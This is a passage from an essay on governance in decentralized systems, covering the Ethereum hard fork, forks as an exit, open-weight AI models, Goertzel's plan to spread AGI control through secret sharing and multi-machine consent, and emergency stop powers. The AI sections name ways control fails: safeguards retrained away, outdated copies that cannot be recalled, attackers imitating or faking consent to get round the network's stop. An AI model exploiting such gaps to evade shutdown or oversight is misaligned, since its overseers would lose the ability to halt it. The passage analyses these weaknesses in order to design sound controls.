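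The remedy that worked was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's software that rewrote the record. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supported the project, Wilcke (2016) said in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body, including the foundation, could make this decision. The foundation would instead use a vote of ether holders to set the default in Geth, its own software. Turnout was 4.5%, according to an essay by Ethereum's inventor cited in Golstein's *Vitalik Buterin* (2017).

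On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into an account from which investors could reclaim their money. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85% of the miners, who run the computers that extend the record, adopted it. Six days later the foundation committed its resources to the new version.

In practice, a small group of developers chose the options, the timetable and the kind of vote. The vote decided what would happen to anyone who simply installed the update. Miners and exchanges could have defeated the plan by refusing the software, which was a real check, but ordinary investors had much less say. DuPont observes that when the code failed, people fell back on personal ties and persuasion, which the code was supposed to make unnecessary.

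Most investors got their money back, but the community needed five weeks and an informal leadership to return it. The community may not be willing to do so again. Three years later, Buterin asked on Twitter how large a theft would justify another such fork, and 63% of almost 14,600 respondents said no theft would, The Defiant reported. People who vote in a Twitter poll may not be typical, and these respondents were not answering just after a theft of their own money.

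### Splitting up as a remedy

The miners who refused the new software kept the old record going, and it became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, so both sides got the version they wanted. Any leader is also limited in what they can impose, because followers who dislike a decision can copy the whole system and leave.

However, copying a system does not preserve everything in it. Buterin, in *Governance*, argues that users can abandon a captured blockchain but cannot rescue assets locked inside a captured application in the same way. Leaving may also break up a community without building another. Nouns, an art project that its members run by voting, let a large enough minority split off with its share of the money. The first group to split off lost half its treasury in three days, mostly because members took their money and left, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its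 treasury in 3 days*.

A split also requires something that can be copied. Ethereum's record could be copied, but residents who disagree about where to put a flood barrier cannot copy their town to try both sites.

### AI models that nobody can recall

People can make any number of copies of an AI model. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model if they have its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A company that publishes a model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model, can later delete its own copy, but it cannot recall the others, see what people do with them or make anyone install a correction.

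Suppose 10,000 organizations download an open model. The developer then discovers a fault and publishes a corrected version, and 95% of them switch to it. This is a good result if the fault was bad advice about drug doses, because hospitals want the right doses and most will update. But if the fault was that the model could help someone make a weapon, the 500 organizations that keep the old version may well include the only one that would use it that way. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

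The same permanence protects people from the model's owner. The company in the seed example steered a million farmers by changing one setting. If it had published its model, farmers could have kept using last year's version, and a rival could have offered that version to everyone else. A government order to cut off farmers in a region that had voted against the government would not have worked either. Most farmers would probably stay with the app that updates itself, though, so the protection depends on someone maintaining the alternative.

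These two effects can't be separated, since both occur because nobody can reach the copies. Delaying release partly helps. A developer can run a new model on its own computers first, fix what goes wrong, and publish the weights once people have learned what the model can do and prepared for it. But the developer has sole control until then, and faults that take years to appear will still emerge too late to fix in every copy.

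### Goertzel's plan to prevent hostile copies

Goertzel wants to run AGI on a worldwide network without an owner, but in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he worries that someone could clone part of the network and replace its beneficial goals with their own. He wants the most dangerous abilities to exist only when the whole network works together, so that no part small enough to steal would have them.

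The key component is the one that decides which step of reasoning to take next. Goertzel would break it into encrypted pieces and spread them over many machines. A simple version of this technique, secret sharing, can hide the number 7 by giving one machine 52 and another 55. They add up to 107, and the last two digits, 07, are the secret. Nobody can learn anything about the secret from one number alone, because the other could be anything. More advanced methods let machines compute with their pieces without putting the secret together, so there would be no complete file to steal.

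High-risk tasks would need approval from many machines. If a task needed approval from 60 out of 100, for example, any 41 could block it by withholding theirs. This would make it possible to stop the system without a central switch, and would be much easier than tracking down 1,000 independent copies. But an attacker who disabled 41 machines could also block useful work.

Goertzel concedes several weak points:

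- An outsider could train an imitation by watching the network's answers for long enough.
- An attacker with many fake identities could supply the required consent.
- A group with genuine authority could still ask for something harmful.
- One careless log file could expose the secret.
- The protection would be weakest at the beginning, before the network had built up much to protect.

He has also only begun to work out the mathematics, and the plan depends on his assumption that dangerous abilities won't fit into a part that someone could copy. A rival who trained a capable model in one data centre would not need to steal anything. The plan also conflicts somewhat with his earlier argument. He expected much of the network's safety to come from thousands of observers inspecting its reasoning, but none of them could read the part that steers it. He proposes audits that reveal selected facts,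 which would help only if the auditors knew what to ask for.

### A central stop in a dispersed system

People can also leave most decisions dispersed but give someone a narrow power to halt the system. Some blockchains already do this. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 able to freeze users' funds and another 19 that could add the ability with minor changes.

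Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts and failures and studied 52 emergency interventions in detail. When a few people held the keys, they typically stopped the damage about 30 minutes after detecting it. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. The researchers weigh this speed against the danger of having such a power at all:

expected cost = standing cost of the power + chance of an emergency × (time to stop × damage per minute + disruption from stopping)

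For example, take a fund of $500 million with a 10% chance each year of a theft that drains $1 million a minute. Leaving aside the disruption, which is the same in each case, the losses are:

| Who can stop it | Time taken | Loss in a theft | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few keyholders | 30 minutes | $30 million | $3 million |
| A council | 75 minutes | $75 million | $7.5 million |
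| A vote | 3 days | $500 million | $50 million |

The council is the better choice if trusting a few keyholders would cost the fund's users over $4.5 million a year more than trusting the council. A vote would be worth the delay only if users strongly distrusted both groups.

In the actual cases, the fastest group did not have the best results. Average success at containing losses was 38% for keyholders, 54% for councils and 88% for votes. But there were only five votes, and they mostly recovered money after someone else had stopped the theft. The groups also faced different emergencies, so the figures don't show that councils are better at the same job.

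Some failures happen too fast for any of them. A theft can be complete within a single transaction, and the E-mini market ran out of buyers in 13 minutes. AI agents may act faster still. An automatic pause makes more sense for such systems, with people deciding whether and when to restart. The pause also has to be applied at a point that all the activity passes through, such as the Chicago exchange for E-minis. Private copies of an open model have no such point, although a large network of agents would still depend on data centres and payments that a government could cut off.

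### Who controls the stop

Whoever can stop a system has power over everyone who needs it. If AI agents run a town's water pumps, an official who can halt them can threaten to cut off the town's water. Pettit calls this kind of power domination. Such power can also spread to new uses. In January 2026 Tether, a company that issues digital dollars, froze $182 million that it linked to Venezuela's state oil company, using the same kind of control that can freeze stolen money.

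Still, the power to halt a system is narrower than the power to direct it, because the official with the switch can stop the pumps but can't make them do anything else. Designers can limit the power to halt even further. Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange run by its users, has an emergency committee that can stop the issue of new tokens but can't prevent people from withdrawing their deposits.

Requiring several keyholders to agree is another common limit. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency:

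| Keys needed | Chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the stop | Chance that too few can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys is better than requiring a single key on both counts, but only if the keyholders fail independently. At Radiant Capital, a lending service, thieves took about $50 million in October 2024 by compromising the devices of several keyholders. The extra keys did not prevent the theft, but a separate council limited the damage by pausing the service on three blockchains within two hours and removing the compromised keyholders that evening.

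Automatic expiry prevents emergency powers from becoming permanent, but it may remove them while people still need them. Balancer, another cryptocurrency exchange, had given its staff a time-limited power to pause certain pools of money. When a thief struck in November 2025, they paused the newer pools in time, but the power had lapsed for older ones, and the thief emptied those. Renewal, however, can keep emergency powers in place indefinitely. Elem and Talmon note that Israel has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency declared in 1948, partly because other laws have come to depend on it. In Kentucky, a governor's emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the legislature extends them, so the person who holds the power does not decide whether to renew it.

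There is less evidence about public logs. The operators of the Stellar blockchain have stepped in to contain at least two incidents, a software bug in October 2025 and a theft in February 2026. Stellar has since designed a procedure in which the operators vote openly on such measures, so anyone can check who supported a freeze. The procedure also lets users argue about the limits before an emergency instead of during one. An open vote should make misuse easier to prove, but somebody still has to act on the proof, which took about a decade at Croatian Wikipedia.
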